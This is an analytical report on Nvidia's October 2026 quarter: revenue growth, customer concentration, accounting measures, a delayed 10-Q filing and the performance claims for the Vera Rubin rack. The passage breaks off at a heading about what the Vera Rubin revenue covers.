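# Nvidia's $115.8 billion quarter and the first sales of Vera Rubin

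## What Nvidia reported and how to read it

Nvidia, an American designer of chips and computer systems, is the largest supplier of the processors companies use to train and run artificial intelligence. On 17 November 2026 it reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the three months to 25 October, 103% more than a year earlier and 20% more than in the previous quarter. Its net profit was $65.3 billion.

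Vera Rubin, the generation of AI systems that Nvidia began shipping during the quarter, brought in about $20 billion, which *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) described as a record debut. Nvidia's commitments to buy parts and manufacturing capacity from its suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion, according to *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (secwatch.observer, 2026), a machine-written summary of the company's filing with the US securities regulator. The company raised its forecast of revenue growth for the financial year ending in January 2028 from 70% to 75%, according to *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* (Wheatley, 2026). Its shares rose in late trading on the day of the results and then fell, by about 13% according to *NVIDIA posts record $115.8 billion in revenue* (AiSeek, 2026), an automated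 news digest.

### What Nvidia sells, and to whom

Nvidia's main product is the graphics processing unit, or GPU, a chip that does a very large number of simple calculations at once. Engineers developed it to draw images for video games, but its design also suits the arithmetic of neural networks. Nvidia now sells much of its output as finished machines. The NVL72, for example, is a rack of 72 linked GPUs, with central processors and networking, that a buyer installs as one computer.

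Most of the buyers run data centres. The largest cloud and internet companies, which the industry calls hyperscalers, include Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta. Smaller firms such as CoreWeave and Nebius buy Nvidia's processors to rent them out. Demand from AI model developers often reaches Nvidia indirectly, through cloud companies' orders for hardware. Anthropic, for instance, gets Nvidia capacity through cloud providers, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026), a reprint of Nvidia's press release.

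Investors treat Nvidia's results as a gauge of spending on AI computing because almost everyone who builds AI data centres at scale buys from it, and it publishes figures every three months. Blackwood (2026), in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*, calculated that sales to data centres made up about 93% of revenue, so little else could move the total. They were already treating the results this way a year earlier, when Fortune's *Nvidia blows past revenue targets and forecasts continued strong demand* (2025) set that quarter's results against investors' worry that the AI market was a bubble. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder and then its chief executive, responded on the call with analysts, "From our vantage point, we see something very different."

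Nvidia's revenue, though, measures only purchases from one supplier. It leaves out the AI chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, as well as the cost of buildings and electricity. Nvidia gave no shipment count or average price for its new racks, as Blackwood pointed out, so outsiders can't tell from revenue alone how much extra computing power customers received. Nvidia also doesn't separate what customers spend on training models from what they spend on inference, the running of finished models for users. A rack that a customer has paid for counts in full even if it is sitting idle, waiting for a power connection. Strong revenue is therefore good evidence that companies wanted to buy AI computers in the autumn of 2026, but much weaker evidence that they were making money with them.

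### The calendar and the two segments

Nvidia's financial year ends on the last Sunday of January and is named after the calendar year in which it ends. Fiscal 2026 ended on 25 January 2026, and fiscal 2027 ends in late January 2027. The quarter to 25 October 2026 is therefore the third quarter of fiscal 2027, but "the October quarter" is less likely to be misread. The July quarter, which Nvidia (2026) reported on in August, ended on 26 July.

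Some coverage mislabels the results. TechPowerUp's headline calls Nvidia's third quarter of fiscal 2027 "Q3 2026" and describes the $115.8 billion of revenue as "earnings", which normally means profit. A post on the filings newsletter footnoted* says the quarter ended on 30 September, though it ended in October. The following quarter has 14 weeks instead of the usual 13, because Nvidia adds a week every few years to keep its year-end on a Sunday in late January. The extra week will make its growth look somewhat faster than it is.

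Nvidia divides its revenue into two segments. In the October quarter, Data Center, which covers AI processors, racks and networking, brought in $107.6 billion. Edge Computing, which covers everything else, brought in $8.2 billion. These categories don't match those for the same quarter of 2025, when Nvidia reported professional graphics ($760 million) and cars ($592 million) separately.

Nvidia divides its Data Center revenue between hyperscalers, at $60.1 billion, and a group it labels AI clouds, industrial and enterprise, at $47.5 billion. A handful of very large customers therefore accounted for just over half of the company's total revenue.

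### From revenue to earnings per share

The table gives the main results under US accounting rules, from Nvidia's release. Dollar amounts are in billions, except for earnings per share.

| | October quarter (to 25 October 2026) | July quarter (to 26 July 2026) | Year-earlier quarter (to 26 October 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $115.8 | $96.2 | $57.0 |
| Gross margin | 74.8% | 75.0% | 73.4% |
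| Operating expenses | $9.2 | $8.4 | $5.8 |
| Operating income | $77.5 | $63.7 | $36.0 |
| Net income | $65.3 | $59.7 | $31.9 |
| Earnings per diluted share | $2.70 | $2.46 | $1.30 |

Revenue is the value of what Nvidia sold and delivered in the period. Orders for later delivery do not count, however firm they are.

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of the products, which are chip manufacturing, memory and rack assembly. Nvidia's was 74.8%, so it kept about $86.7 billion of its revenue after direct costs of about $29.2 billion. That margin is very high for a company that sells physical goods. Analysts watch small changes closely because one percentage point is now worth more than $1 billion a quarter.

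Operating income is what remains of revenue after subtracting the cost of the products and operating expenses, which are chiefly research, sales and administration. Out of every $100 of revenue in the October quarter, roughly $25 went on the products, $8 went on operating expenses, and $67 was operating income, up from $63 a year earlier. Most of that increase came from scale, because revenue rose by 103% over the year while operating expenses rose by 57%.

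Net income comes after taxes, interest, and gains or losses on investments, which can distort a comparison between quarters. From the July quarter to the October quarter, operating income rose by 22% but net income by only 9%, probably because July's net income was unusually high. Nvidia expects a tax rate of 16% to 18% for the full year. Tax at that rate would have cut July's operating income of $63.7 billion to less than $54 billion, yet net income was $59.7 billion. Unless a one-off tax item explains the difference, around $6 billion of July's profit came from outside the ordinary business, most likely from gains on stakes in other companies. The same calculation for the October quarter gives between $63.6 billion and $65.1 billion, very close to the $65.3 billion that Nvidia reported. So nearly all of the October profit came from selling products, and operating income is the better guide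 to how that business grew.

Earnings per share is net income divided by the number of shares. "Diluted" means the count includes shares that employees and others have a right to receive but do not yet hold. Nvidia's diluted earnings of $2.70 per share imply about 24.2 billion shares, down from roughly 24.5 billion a year earlier. The count fell because Nvidia buys back its own stock, so earnings per share grew slightly faster (108%) than net income (105%). Nvidia spent $28.1 billion on buybacks and dividends in the quarter, equal to 43% of net income.

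### GAAP and non-GAAP

The figures in the table follow GAAP, the generally accepted accounting principles that US listed companies must use. Like most technology companies, Nvidia also publishes "non-GAAP" figures that exclude items it considers unrepresentative of its business. Companies choose these adjustments, so readers have to check what they contain.

Nvidia recently changed its non-GAAP figures. For years they left out stock-based compensation, the shares it gives employees as part of their pay. This practice is common across the industry, but critics object that wages are a real cost in whatever form a company pays them. Nvidia's non-GAAP figures now include that cost, according to Blackwood. Wheatley, however, described the non-GAAP earnings of $2.68 a share as coming before costs "such as stock compensation".

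The numbers support Blackwood. Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Third Quarter Fiscal 2026 Results*, from November 2025, reported non-GAAP operating income of $37.8 billion, $1.7 billion higher than the GAAP figure of $36.0 billion. In the October quarter of 2026, revenue was twice as large, but the gap was only about $0.4 billion ($77.9 billion against $77.5 billion). It could hardly have shrunk that far if Nvidia were still excluding stock pay. Nvidia has also recalculated older figures to match, changing the year-earlier non-GAAP gross margin from 73.6% to 73.5%.

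Non-GAAP profits in articles from 2025 are not directly comparable with those in the new report. For the October quarter, the choice between GAAP and non-GAAP figures now matters very little, with gross margins of 74.8% under GAAP and 74.9% under non-GAAP, and earnings of $2.70 and $2.68 a share. Unusually, non-GAAP earnings are lower than GAAP earnings, even though non-GAAP operating income is higher. The adjustments must therefore remove some income recorded below the operating line, most likely investment gains.

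### Guidance and consensus

Share prices already contain a forecast, so investors judge results against expectations as much as against the past. Two kinds of forecast matter here.

Along with the October results, Nvidia issued guidance, its own forecast, of $130.0 billion in revenue for the next quarter, plus or minus 3%, or $126.1 billion to $133.9 billion. Managers have good reason to be cautious with guidance, since a miss hurts their credibility more than a surplus helps it. In November 2025, as Fortune reported, Nvidia forecast revenue of $63.7 billion to $66.3 billion for the quarter that ended in January 2026. Nvidia (2026) reported in February that actual revenue was $68.1 billion, above the top of the range. Investors who have seen this happen may come to expect it, so a result in line with guidance can disappoint them.

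Nvidia beat the consensus, the average forecast of the analysts who follow it, on every line that Wheatley listed for the October quarter. Revenue was $115.8 billion, about 6% above the forecast of $109.1 billion. Non-GAAP earnings were $2.68 a share, 8% above the forecast of $2.48. Data Center revenue was $107.6 billion against a forecast of $101.9 billion, which accounts for about $5.7 billion of the $6.7 billion by which total revenue beat the consensus. If both revenue averages come from the same set of analysts, the remaining $1 billion or so came from Edge Computing, a large surprise for a segment with sales of $8.2 billion.

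The significance of a "beat" like this depends on how good the consensus forecast was. Analysts build their models around the company's guidance, and their forecasts can be far off where there is none. Kyal (2026), in *Nvidia postQ*, gives an example from August. Before the July quarter's results, the average forecast for revenue growth in fiscal 2028 was 44%; Nvidia then announced that it expected about 70%. The gap suggests that analysts knew much less than the company about its order book, and a 6% surplus in a single quarter is small by comparison. The surplus does show that the shares didn't fall afterwards because the quarter's sales or profits missed analysts' forecasts.

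### The date of the report and the status of the figures

Nvidia published the results on Tuesday 17 November, after the US stock market had closed, and its filing reached the regulator at 4:20 p.m. New York time. Some coverage is dated the 18th. Blackwood and Shilov published the next day, while Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) is time-stamped 6:29 a.m. on the 18th in China, which was early evening on the 17th in New York. Investors could first trade on the results during normal market hours on Wednesday the 18th.

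That afternoon Nvidia published an earnings release with a commentary from Colette Kress, the finance chief and then also interim chief executive. The full quarterly report, which US companies file on a form called the 10-Q, contains the complete accounts and a discussion of risks. Nvidia nearly always files it on the day of the results. footnoted*'s *Nvidia breaks its cycle…* (2026) found that the last exception was in May 2024, when the 10-Q came a week after the results. This time the company promised the 10-Q "in the coming weeks" and posted a supplement of additional, unaudited figures on its website.

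Nvidia then missed the 4 December deadline for its 10-Q. In a notice to the regulator, it disclosed "material weaknesses" in its controls over financial reporting, as Dina (2026) reported in *Nvidia material weaknesses delay its 10-Q as board probe reaches Puri*. A material weakness is a flaw serious enough that a significant error in the accounts could get past the company's checks, whether or not anyone has found one. Nvidia knew of no misstatement in the financial statements it had already issued and had announced no restatement, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Delays 10-Q Filing After Disclosing Material Control Weaknesses* (2026), and it expected to file within the five extra days that the rules allow. The assurance about misstatements does not cover the October quarter, whose 10-Q was still outstanding on 6 December. Until it is filed, the figures for that quarter rest on the company's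 own release.

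## How revenue doubled in a year

Nvidia's revenue grew 18% to 22% in each of the five quarters to October 2026, a pace that doubles sales in about a year. The figures below come from Nvidia's quarterly series and, for the October quarter, its November release. Dollar amounts are in billions.

| Quarter ending | Revenue | Rise on previous quarter | Growth on previous quarter | Growth on a year earlier |
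|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $57.0 | $10.3 | 22% | 62% |
| January 2026 | $68.1 | $11.1 | 20% | 73% |
| April 2026 | $81.6 | $13.5 | 20% | 85% |
| July 2026 | $96.2 | $14.6 | 18% | 106% |
| October 2026 | $115.8 | $19.6 | 20% | 103% |

Nvidia's revenue grew by an average of 19.4% a quarter, slightly more than the 18.9% needed to double in a year. Growth compounds, so a business with $100 of quarterly sales that grows by 20% a quarter has sales of $120 after one quarter, $144 after two, $173 after three and $207 after four.

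The last column shows growth over a year, which combines the four latest quarterly rates, so it changes when an old quarter drops out as well as when a new one comes in. It fell from 106% to 103% in October, even though quarterly growth rose from 18% to 20%, because the 22% of October 2025 had dropped out. July's 106% was partly due to a weak July quarter in 2025, when revenue grew by only 6% and sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia made for China, fell by $4 billion, according to Alpha Spread's *Q2-2026 Earnings Call*, a machine-written summary of that August's call with analysts.

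To keep growing by a fifth, Nvidia has to add more dollars each quarter. On the company's earnings call a year ago, Colette Kress described a rise of $10 billion in one quarter as a record (*NVDA Q3 2026 Earnings Call*, 2025). The latest rise was nearly twice that. Another 20% on top of $115.8 billion would be about $23 billion, close to Nvidia's total revenue of $26.0 billion in the quarter to April 2024.

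### Where the extra $58.8 billion came from

Data Center accounted for $56.4 billion of the year's increase, or 96%. The table divides the increase by customer group, in billions of dollars. The shares don't add up to 100% because of rounding.

| | October quarter 2025 | October quarter 2026 | Increase | Growth | Share of increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers | $35.1 | $60.1 | $25.0 | 71% | 42% |
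| AI clouds, industrial and enterprise | $16.1 | $47.5 | $31.4 | 195% | 53% |
| Edge Computing | $5.8 | $8.2 | $2.4 | 42% | 4% |
| Total | $57.0 | $115.8 | $58.8 | 103% | |

More than half of the growth therefore came from outside the hyperscalers. In August, Kress said these customers made up about half of the Data Center business (Estrada, 2026, *Nvidia CFO says about half of its data center business comes from…*). In Nvidia's own figures, their share was 45% in the July quarter and 44% in the October quarter, up from 31% in October 2025.

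The group that contributed more of the growth changed during the year. In the April quarter, sales to hyperscalers rose by only $0.8 billion, while sales to the other group rose by $12.1 billion. In the October quarter, hyperscalers again contributed more, adding $11.4 billion against the other group's $7.2 billion. The April figures alone were therefore a poor guide to whether the largest cloud companies would keep increasing their orders.

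The split also depends on how Nvidia classifies its customers. During the July quarter it moved one unnamed company from the second group to the hyperscalers because the company's business model had changed, and it revised the earlier quarters to match. The difference between the revised figures and those issued with the April results gives that company's purchases: $0.3 billion in the July quarter of 2025, $4.8 billion in October, $8.4 billion in January 2026 and $5.2 billion in April. One buyer that most readers would have placed among the smaller customers therefore supplied about 12% of Nvidia's revenue in the January quarter.

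The move also affects the most striking growth rate in the table, the 195% that secwatch.observer took from Nvidia's filing. That rate is calculated from the revised base of $16.1 billion, down from $20.9 billion under the old labels. Under those labels, the group would have grown by less than 195% unless the company that moved bought more than about $14 billion of equipment in the October quarter.

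Nvidia doesn't break down the second group, so nobody can tell from these figures how much went to AI cloud companies, governments and ordinary firms. AI laboratories are even harder to place. Those that buy their own machines appear as customers, but those that rent from cloud companies, as Anthropic does, do not. Part of the $60.1 billion of hyperscaler purchases and part of the $47.5 billion therefore come from demand by laboratories that rent.

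Data Center revenue also combines computing, which covers processors and the machines built around them, and networking, which covers the equipment that joins processors and racks so that they can work on one task. Nvidia's November release gives a single figure for both, but an older split gives a rough idea of networking's share. In the July quarter of 2025, networking brought in $7.3 billion, about 18% of Data Center revenue, according to Alpha Spread's summary. At that share, it would have contributed about $10 billion of the $56.4 billion increase. The true figure is probably higher, because networking sales had grown by 98% in the year to that quarter, compared with 56% for Data Center as a whole.

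### How few customers buy most of it

US rules require a listed company to disclose any customer that provides 10% or more of its revenue. Nvidia has not yet filed its 10-Q for the October quarter, so the latest disclosure covers the July quarter. One direct customer accounted for 16% of that quarter's revenue, or about $15 billion, according to EconoTimes' *One Direct Customer Accounted for 16% of Nvidia's Quarterly Sales* (2026). Over the first half of fiscal 2027, three direct customers accounted for 16%, 15% and 13% of revenue. Together they provided 44% of the half's $177.8 billion, or roughly $78 billion.

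Individual buyers' orders can vary a lot within those six months. If only one direct customer exceeded 10% of revenue in the July quarter, then the buyer with 15% of half-year revenue must have bought mostly in the April quarter, when it would have accounted for about a fifth of all revenue.

Nvidia's *Segment Information*, a note to its annual accounts, defines direct customers as those who buy from Nvidia itself, who need not be the companies that use the machines. They include distributors, server manufacturers, and some cloud companies and AI developers. Indirect customers, such as AI cloud companies, other firms and public bodies, buy through the direct ones. A manufacturer that builds servers for four cloud companies would therefore appear as one very large customer, while a cloud company that splits its orders among several manufacturers might not appear at all.

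This makes it hard to tell whether Nvidia is becoming more dependent on a few buyers. The Information's *Nvidia's Growing Dependence On a Few Big Customers* argued that it was, and that some of those buyers might cut back over time. Nvidia's filings supported that view in 2025. Fortune (2025) reported in August that two direct customers had supplied 23% and 16% of the July quarter's revenue, up from 14% and 11% a year before. More recent figures point the other way. The largest direct customer's share of revenue fell from 23% in the July 2025 quarter to 16% in the July 2026 quarter, and hyperscalers' share fell from 62% in October 2025 to 52% in October 2026.

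Both measures count purchasers. If several AI cloud companies buy processors to rent to the same two or three laboratories, sales are spread over more customers but still depend on the same few sources of demand. Sales have become less concentrated among purchasers, but Nvidia's disclosures don't show whether the same is true among the end users of the processors.

### More machines, larger machines or higher prices

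Data Center revenue grew by a factor of 2.1 in the year. The growth could have come from more systems sold, higher average revenue per system, or both, and the split can't be determined without a shipment count. Nvidia could have sold 110% more systems at the same average price, or 40% more at prices 50% higher, and reported the same total.

The only figure for output dates from August 2025, when factories were producing 1,000 racks a week of the GB300, a Blackwell Ultra system, according to Alpha Spread's summary. If they kept that pace through the following quarter, Data Center revenue came to about $3.9 million per rack. That is a ceiling on the average price of a rack, since the revenue included other products and output may have risen. At the same revenue per rack, Nvidia would have needed about 2,100 racks a week to reach the sales of October 2026. Some of those sales were of Vera Rubin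 racks, a different product, so the real number could be well below that.

The accounts suggest that Nvidia did not simply charge more for the same goods. Direct costs were 26.6% of revenue in the October quarter of 2025, or about $15.2 billion. A year later they were about $29.2 billion, an increase of 92%. If Nvidia had doubled its prices while selling the same machines at the same cost, its gross margin would have risen from 73% to about 87%, but it rose by only 1.4 percentage points.

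A wider gross margin accounts for roughly a tenth of the $58.8 billion increase in revenue. At the 2025 margin, Nvidia would have earned about $110 billion in revenue on its $29.2 billion of costs, about $6 billion less than it reported. The rest of the increase came with a proportional rise in the cost of making the hardware.

Customers could have spent more on that hardware for several reasons. Nvidia may have sold more systems, which is the possibility that matters most for estimating the world's supply of AI computing. It may also have sold systems that included more of the components. When a customer buys a finished rack instead of separate GPUs, Nvidia also sells the central processors, switches and cabling, so revenue per GPU rises even if the price of a GPU doesn't. Suppliers may also have charged more for parts, especially memory, and Nvidia may have passed the increase on. Nvidia's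 published figures don't separate these effects. The doubling of revenue doesn't necessarily mean that Nvidia delivered twice as many processors, and it would be a mistake to attribute most of it to higher margins.

Even a count of racks or processors would not show how much computing power Nvidia sold, because a new generation normally does more calculations per processor than the last. Customers who spend twice as much can therefore get more than twice the computing power.

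### When a sale counts

Under US accounting rules, a company records revenue when control of the goods passes to the customer, even if the customer hasn't yet paid or started running the machine. For hardware, this usually happens on shipment or delivery, depending on the contract.

The gap between the sale and use of an AI system can be long. Nvidia may sell processors and boards to a manufacturer, which assembles them into a rack and tests it. The rack then goes to a data centre, where technicians connect it to power, cooling and the network. If the manufacturer is Nvidia's direct customer, Nvidia can record its revenue when it sells the parts. A later delay, such as a late connection to the electricity grid, does not undo the sale.

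According to Nvidia's November release, reprinted by TechPowerUp, Vera Rubin racks were running at CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Oracle and Nebius, and were due to come online soon at SpaceXSI, another company building large AI data centres. Nvidia did not say how much of SpaceXSI's equipment it had already counted in the October quarter.

Because Nvidia counts sales so early, its revenue tends to rise before the computing power available to users does, and problems at data centres show up late in its accounts. A buyer whose buildings fall behind schedule may still accept the machines it has ordered and then order fewer in later quarters, so Nvidia's sales would not show the delay until then.

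Nvidia also often collects payment after it records the revenue. At the end of October, customers owed it $81 billion, according to Insider's *NVIDIA reported $115.8 billion in revenue for the third quarter of 2027* (2026), an AI-assisted analysis of the company's filings. That equals 70% of the quarter's revenue, or about 64 days of sales. Insider attributed the amount owed to the Vera Rubin rollout and longer payment terms for customers that Nvidia considers reliable.

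If Nvidia shipped many of its new racks late in the quarter, the bills were recent and the cash should arrive within weeks. If it gave customers longer to pay, it is lending them the price of the equipment until they do. Some of those customers might have bought less if they had had to pay sooner, so part of the growth in revenue may depend on Nvidia's willingness to wait for its money. Nobody outside the company can tell how much of the $81 billion comes from late shipments and how much from longer payment terms.

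### Why net income grew more slowly than operating income

July's investment gains explain why net income rose by only 9% in the October quarter while operating income rose by 22%. Nvidia owns shares in other companies, including some of its customers, and gains on those shares count toward net income but not operating income. When a listed company's share price rises, accounting rules require Nvidia to record the gain that quarter, even if it hasn't sold any shares. Stakes in private companies generally get a new value when a new funding round sets a price.

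Nvidia's non-GAAP figures exclude such gains, so the difference between GAAP and non-GAAP earnings per share is a good estimate of their size. Non-GAAP earnings for the July quarter were $2.22 a share, as Estrada reported, compared with $2.46 under GAAP. Across about 24.3 billion shares, the 24-cent difference comes to $5.8 billion after tax, close to the estimate of around $6 billion based on July's tax rate. In the October quarter, the difference was only 2 cents a share, or about $0.5 billion.

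Excluding these items, net income rose by about $10.9 billion, from $53.9 billion to $64.8 billion. The gains shrank by about $5.3 billion, which left the $5.6 billion increase that Nvidia reported under GAAP. Non-GAAP earnings per share grew by 21%, almost as fast as operating income, so the business of selling computers did not slow down in October.

If the shares of AI companies fell sharply, Nvidia would have to record losses on its stakes, and its net income could drop even in a quarter when it sold more machines than ever.

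### Profit and cash

Operating cash flow is the cash a company takes in from customers, less what it pays to suppliers, staff and the tax authorities. Free cash flow is what remains after it has also paid for buildings and equipment. Profit and cash flow should be similar over many years, but they can differ widely in a single quarter, especially at a fast-growing company.

Suppose Nvidia sells $100 of equipment in September and gives the buyer 90 days to pay. Its accounts for the October quarter show the full $100 as revenue and about $67 as operating income. The cash arrives in December, in the next quarter, while Nvidia may already have paid its suppliers for the parts. If sales grow 20% each quarter, customers' unpaid bills grow too, and Nvidia collects less cash than it reports in revenue for as long as the growth lasts.

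This happened in the July quarter, when free cash flow fell by $27 billion while revenue rose by $14.6 billion. *Nvidia's Blockbuster Quarter Has One Ugly Loose End* (Ehsan, 2026) linked the drop to longer payment terms. Investment gains that quarter widened the gap between profit and cash further, because a rise in the value of shares Nvidia still holds adds to profit but brings in no cash.

This kind of fall in cash flow may be harmless, because the customers owe the money and Nvidia receives it a quarter late if they pay on time. It is more worrying if the customers who need extra time also depend on borrowing, since Nvidia eventually takes a loss on bills they can't pay. A fall in the amount owed relative to sales over the next few quarters would suggest that the delay was harmless. In the October quarter the amount owed was still rising in dollar terms. Inventory, the stock of parts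 and unsold products, was also rising as Nvidia prepared for Vera Rubin, and reached $39.7 billion, according to Insider. Both increases held back cash relative to profit.

Nvidia returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in the quarter. In August, it reported returning about $26.0 billion in the July quarter. The two quarters total $54.1 billion, more than the $41.1 billion Nvidia reported in February for all of fiscal 2026.

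Nvidia spent most of the October money, an estimated $21.7 billion, on share repurchases. The estimate comes from the board's repurchase limits: Nvidia had $99.0 billion of permission left at the end of July, the board added $150 billion in September, and $227.3 billion remained at the end of October. Most of the rest went to dividends. Nvidia paid $0.25 a share on 1 October, about $6 billion in total, up from $0.01 a share in April.

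Nvidia plans to use the remaining $227.3 billion through fiscal 2028, according to Insider. Spread evenly over the five quarters to January 2028, that is about $45 billion a quarter, more than twice what it spent on repurchases in October. To spend at that rate, Nvidia would need to collect cash from customers roughly as fast as it reports profits.

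## Vera Rubin and its $20 billion

About $20 billion of the October quarter's revenue came from Vera Rubin, a family of products that Nvidia had only begun shipping in August. The family is named after an American astronomer. Its main product is the Vera Rubin NVL72, a liquid-cooled rack with 72 Rubin graphics processors and 36 Vera central processors.

### Inside the rack

The Rubin GPU does most of the arithmetic. Neural networks mostly multiply large tables of numbers, and the chip saves time by storing those numbers coarsely, in as few as four bits each. One Rubin GPU can reach 35 petaflops, or 35 million billion calculations a second, when training a model with four-bit numbers, according to Nvidia's product page. The page lists 50 petaflops for inference, but that is a "sparse" rating, which a chip reaches only when it can skip multiplications by zero.

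Each GPU has 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips mounted beside the processor. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the GPU has to read the parts of the model it needs from memory to produce each one. At the listed speed of 19.2 terabytes a second, reading all 288 gigabytes takes 15 milliseconds. If every token required a full read, the GPU could produce only about 67 tokens a second for a single user, however fast its arithmetic was. Operators can produce more tokens in total by serving many users with each read, but memory speed still often limits how fast a model can answer.

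The Vera central processor runs the ordinary software around the model. It prepares data, schedules work and runs the programs that AI agents call on. It has 88 cores and up to 1.5 terabytes of slower memory. Nvidia joins one Vera to two Rubins through a link fast enough for each chip to use the other's memory directly, according to Nvidia's June 2026 datasheet.

Large models don't fit on one GPU. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 500 gigabytes in four-bit form, plus working data for each user, so engineers split it across several GPUs. The GPUs then have to exchange partial results many times for every token. Inside the rack, these exchanges travel over NVLink, Nvidia's own connection, through switches that link every GPU to every other at 3 terabytes a second. The switches also do some of the addition needed to combine results, which reduces traffic. This design lets software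 treat the 72 GPUs as one very large processor.

Data travels between racks over Ethernet or InfiniBand, a type of network common in supercomputers. Each GPU's share of that connection is 0.45 terabytes a second, less than a sixth of its NVLink speed, so engineers try to keep the most frequent exchanges within a rack and use the slower network to join racks for larger jobs, such as training.

The platform launched with six chips, according to Signal Integrity Journal's coverage: the two processors, the NVLink switch, a network card, an Ethernet switch and a chip that manages storage and security. In March 2026 Nvidia added a seventh, the Groq 3 LPX, which generates text very quickly for services that can charge more for speed. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* describes how the seven chips go into five types of rack. But Jensen Huang said on the August earnings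 call that he expected most data centres to use only the NVL72, according to FactSet's transcript, *NVIDIA Corp. (NVDA) Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026).

### How much faster than Blackwell

Nvidia sold two main versions of the Blackwell rack, the GB200 and the later GB300 (Blackwell Ultra). The June datasheet compares eight-GPU servers from the Rubin and first Blackwell generations, and the same ratios should roughly hold for full racks. The table applies them to the NVL72, with the two bandwidth ratios adjusted for the lower speeds on the current product page.

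| | Vera Rubin NVL72 | Compared with the first Blackwell rack |
|---|---|---|
| Four-bit calculation in training | 2,520 petaflops | about 4 times |
| High-bandwidth memory | 20.7 terabytes | about 1.6 times |
| Memory bandwidth | 1,400 terabytes a second | about 2.6 times |
| NVLink bandwidth | 216 terabytes a second | about 1.7 times |

Vera Rubin has a smaller advantage over Blackwell Ultra, which had 1.5 times the four-bit computing speed and memory of the first Blackwell, according to Nvidia's account of Blackwell Ultra's benchmark debut. Vera Rubin therefore has roughly 2.5 times Blackwell Ultra's computing speed and almost the same memory. These are Nvidia's peak figures, which real work seldom reaches.

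Two of the figures fell between June and the start of sales. The datasheet, which Nvidia marked as preliminary, listed 22 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth per GPU and 3.6 terabytes a second of NVLink bandwidth. The product page now lists 19.2 and 3, reductions of 13% and 17%. Neither document gives a reason. Nvidia may have accepted slower memory to get enough of it during a shortage, but that wouldn't explain the slower NVLink.

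Nvidia's product page lists 40,000 Rubin GPUs for a 100-megawatt site. That is 2.5 kilowatts for each GPU, or 180 kilowatts for each NVL72 rack, including its share of cooling and other equipment. The count assumes a large site built to Nvidia's design. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia doubles down on AI factories* (2026) reported Nvidia's finding that managing power across a whole site could make room for 40% more GPUs. If the 40,000 already includes that gain, a site without such management would need about 250 kilowatts for each rack.

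Nvidia estimated in August that it earned about $25 billion for each gigawatt of Blackwell capacity. The sales of October 2025 came to at most about $3.9 million a rack, which at that rate implies that a Blackwell rack needs no more than about 155 kilowatts. A Vera Rubin rack therefore seems to need at least 15% more power, so it has to do at least 15% more work to match Blackwell's work per unit of electricity.

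It does much more than that, though estimates differ widely. Nvidia's main claim is that it produces up to ten times as many tokens per megawatt as the GB200 on Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. An operator can run a rack to serve many users slowly or a few users quickly, and the ratio between two machines changes along that range. Nvidia's "up to" figure is the ratio at the most favourable point.

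CoreWeave also measured a tenfold gain. SiliconANGLE reported that CoreWeave's test used another model, DeepSeek's R1, on early production racks. CoreWeave called the result a starting point and expected further tuning to improve it.

Tuning can also speed up the old machine, which makes the tenfold figure hard to interpret. According to SiliconANGLE, CoreWeave showed that software changes alone had raised the GB200's output per megawatt more than fourfold in three months. The advantage over a tuned GB200 would be tenfold if CoreWeave's comparison used the tuned version, but about 2.5 times if it used the GB200 from before those changes.

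MLPerf, a set of industry benchmarks with the same rules for all companies, offers a stricter comparison. In its first MLPerf submission, Vera Rubin NVL72 had up to 3.7 times the throughput of the GB300, according to Nvidia's *MLPerf Benchmarks*. In an earlier round, the GB300 had beaten the GB200 by up to 45% per GPU. Together, these results imply about 5.4 times the throughput of the GB200, or a little under 5 times per megawatt if Vera Rubin uses 15% more power. That is about half the advertised gain, though the estimate is rough because the rounds used different tests. Nvidia submitted the results itself.

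Other claims rest less on measurement. Nvidia projects that Vera Rubin can train a ten-trillion-parameter model with a quarter as many GPUs. Its projected tenfold gain for the eight-GPU server compares Rubin's sparse rating with Blackwell's ordinary, "dense" one, which favours the newer chip. On the August call, Colette Kress claimed 30 times the throughput per megawatt of Blackwell Ultra. The product page gives a similar figure, up to 35 times, but only for an NVL72 working alongside Groq racks.

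Someone estimating the world's supply of AI computing could reasonably assume that a Vera Rubin rack delivers 2.5 to 4 times the performance of a Blackwell Ultra rack. The lower figure comes from the specifications and the upper one from Nvidia's best MLPerf result.

### From announcement to shipment

In November 2025 Nvidia expected Vera Rubin to arrive in the second half of 2026, according to the broker Longport's summary of that month's earnings call. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3* reported that the company launched the platform at the start of 2026 and began producing its components in the spring. CoreWeave had early racks to test by July. On 26 August Kress told analysts that production shipments had begun earlier that month. Nvidia therefore met its schedule from the previous autumn, though with slower memory and links than it had listed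 in June.

In its August results, Nvidia described Vera Rubin as "ramping into full production", the same month it made the first production shipments. The phrase seems to describe suppliers' factories and doesn't mean that customers already had many racks.

Microsoft was an early recipient of Vera Rubin, according to Tom's Hardware, and Nvidia's August results listed CoreWeave and Google among the partners with racks running. By November the list also included Oracle and Nebius. *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) reported that hyperscalers put the new racks into service in about a month, half the time they had needed for Blackwell.

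The rack's design helps explain the difference. Blackwell was the first generation that Nvidia sold as a 72-GPU rack, and Huang recalled in August that the company had to reinvent its supply chain to build it. Vera Rubin uses the third version of the same basic rack, so customers that had installed liquid cooling for Blackwell could reuse much of their preparation. Nvidia also replaced the cables inside the rack's trays with circuit boards, and estimates that this change makes assembly 18 times faster.

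### What the $20 billion covers

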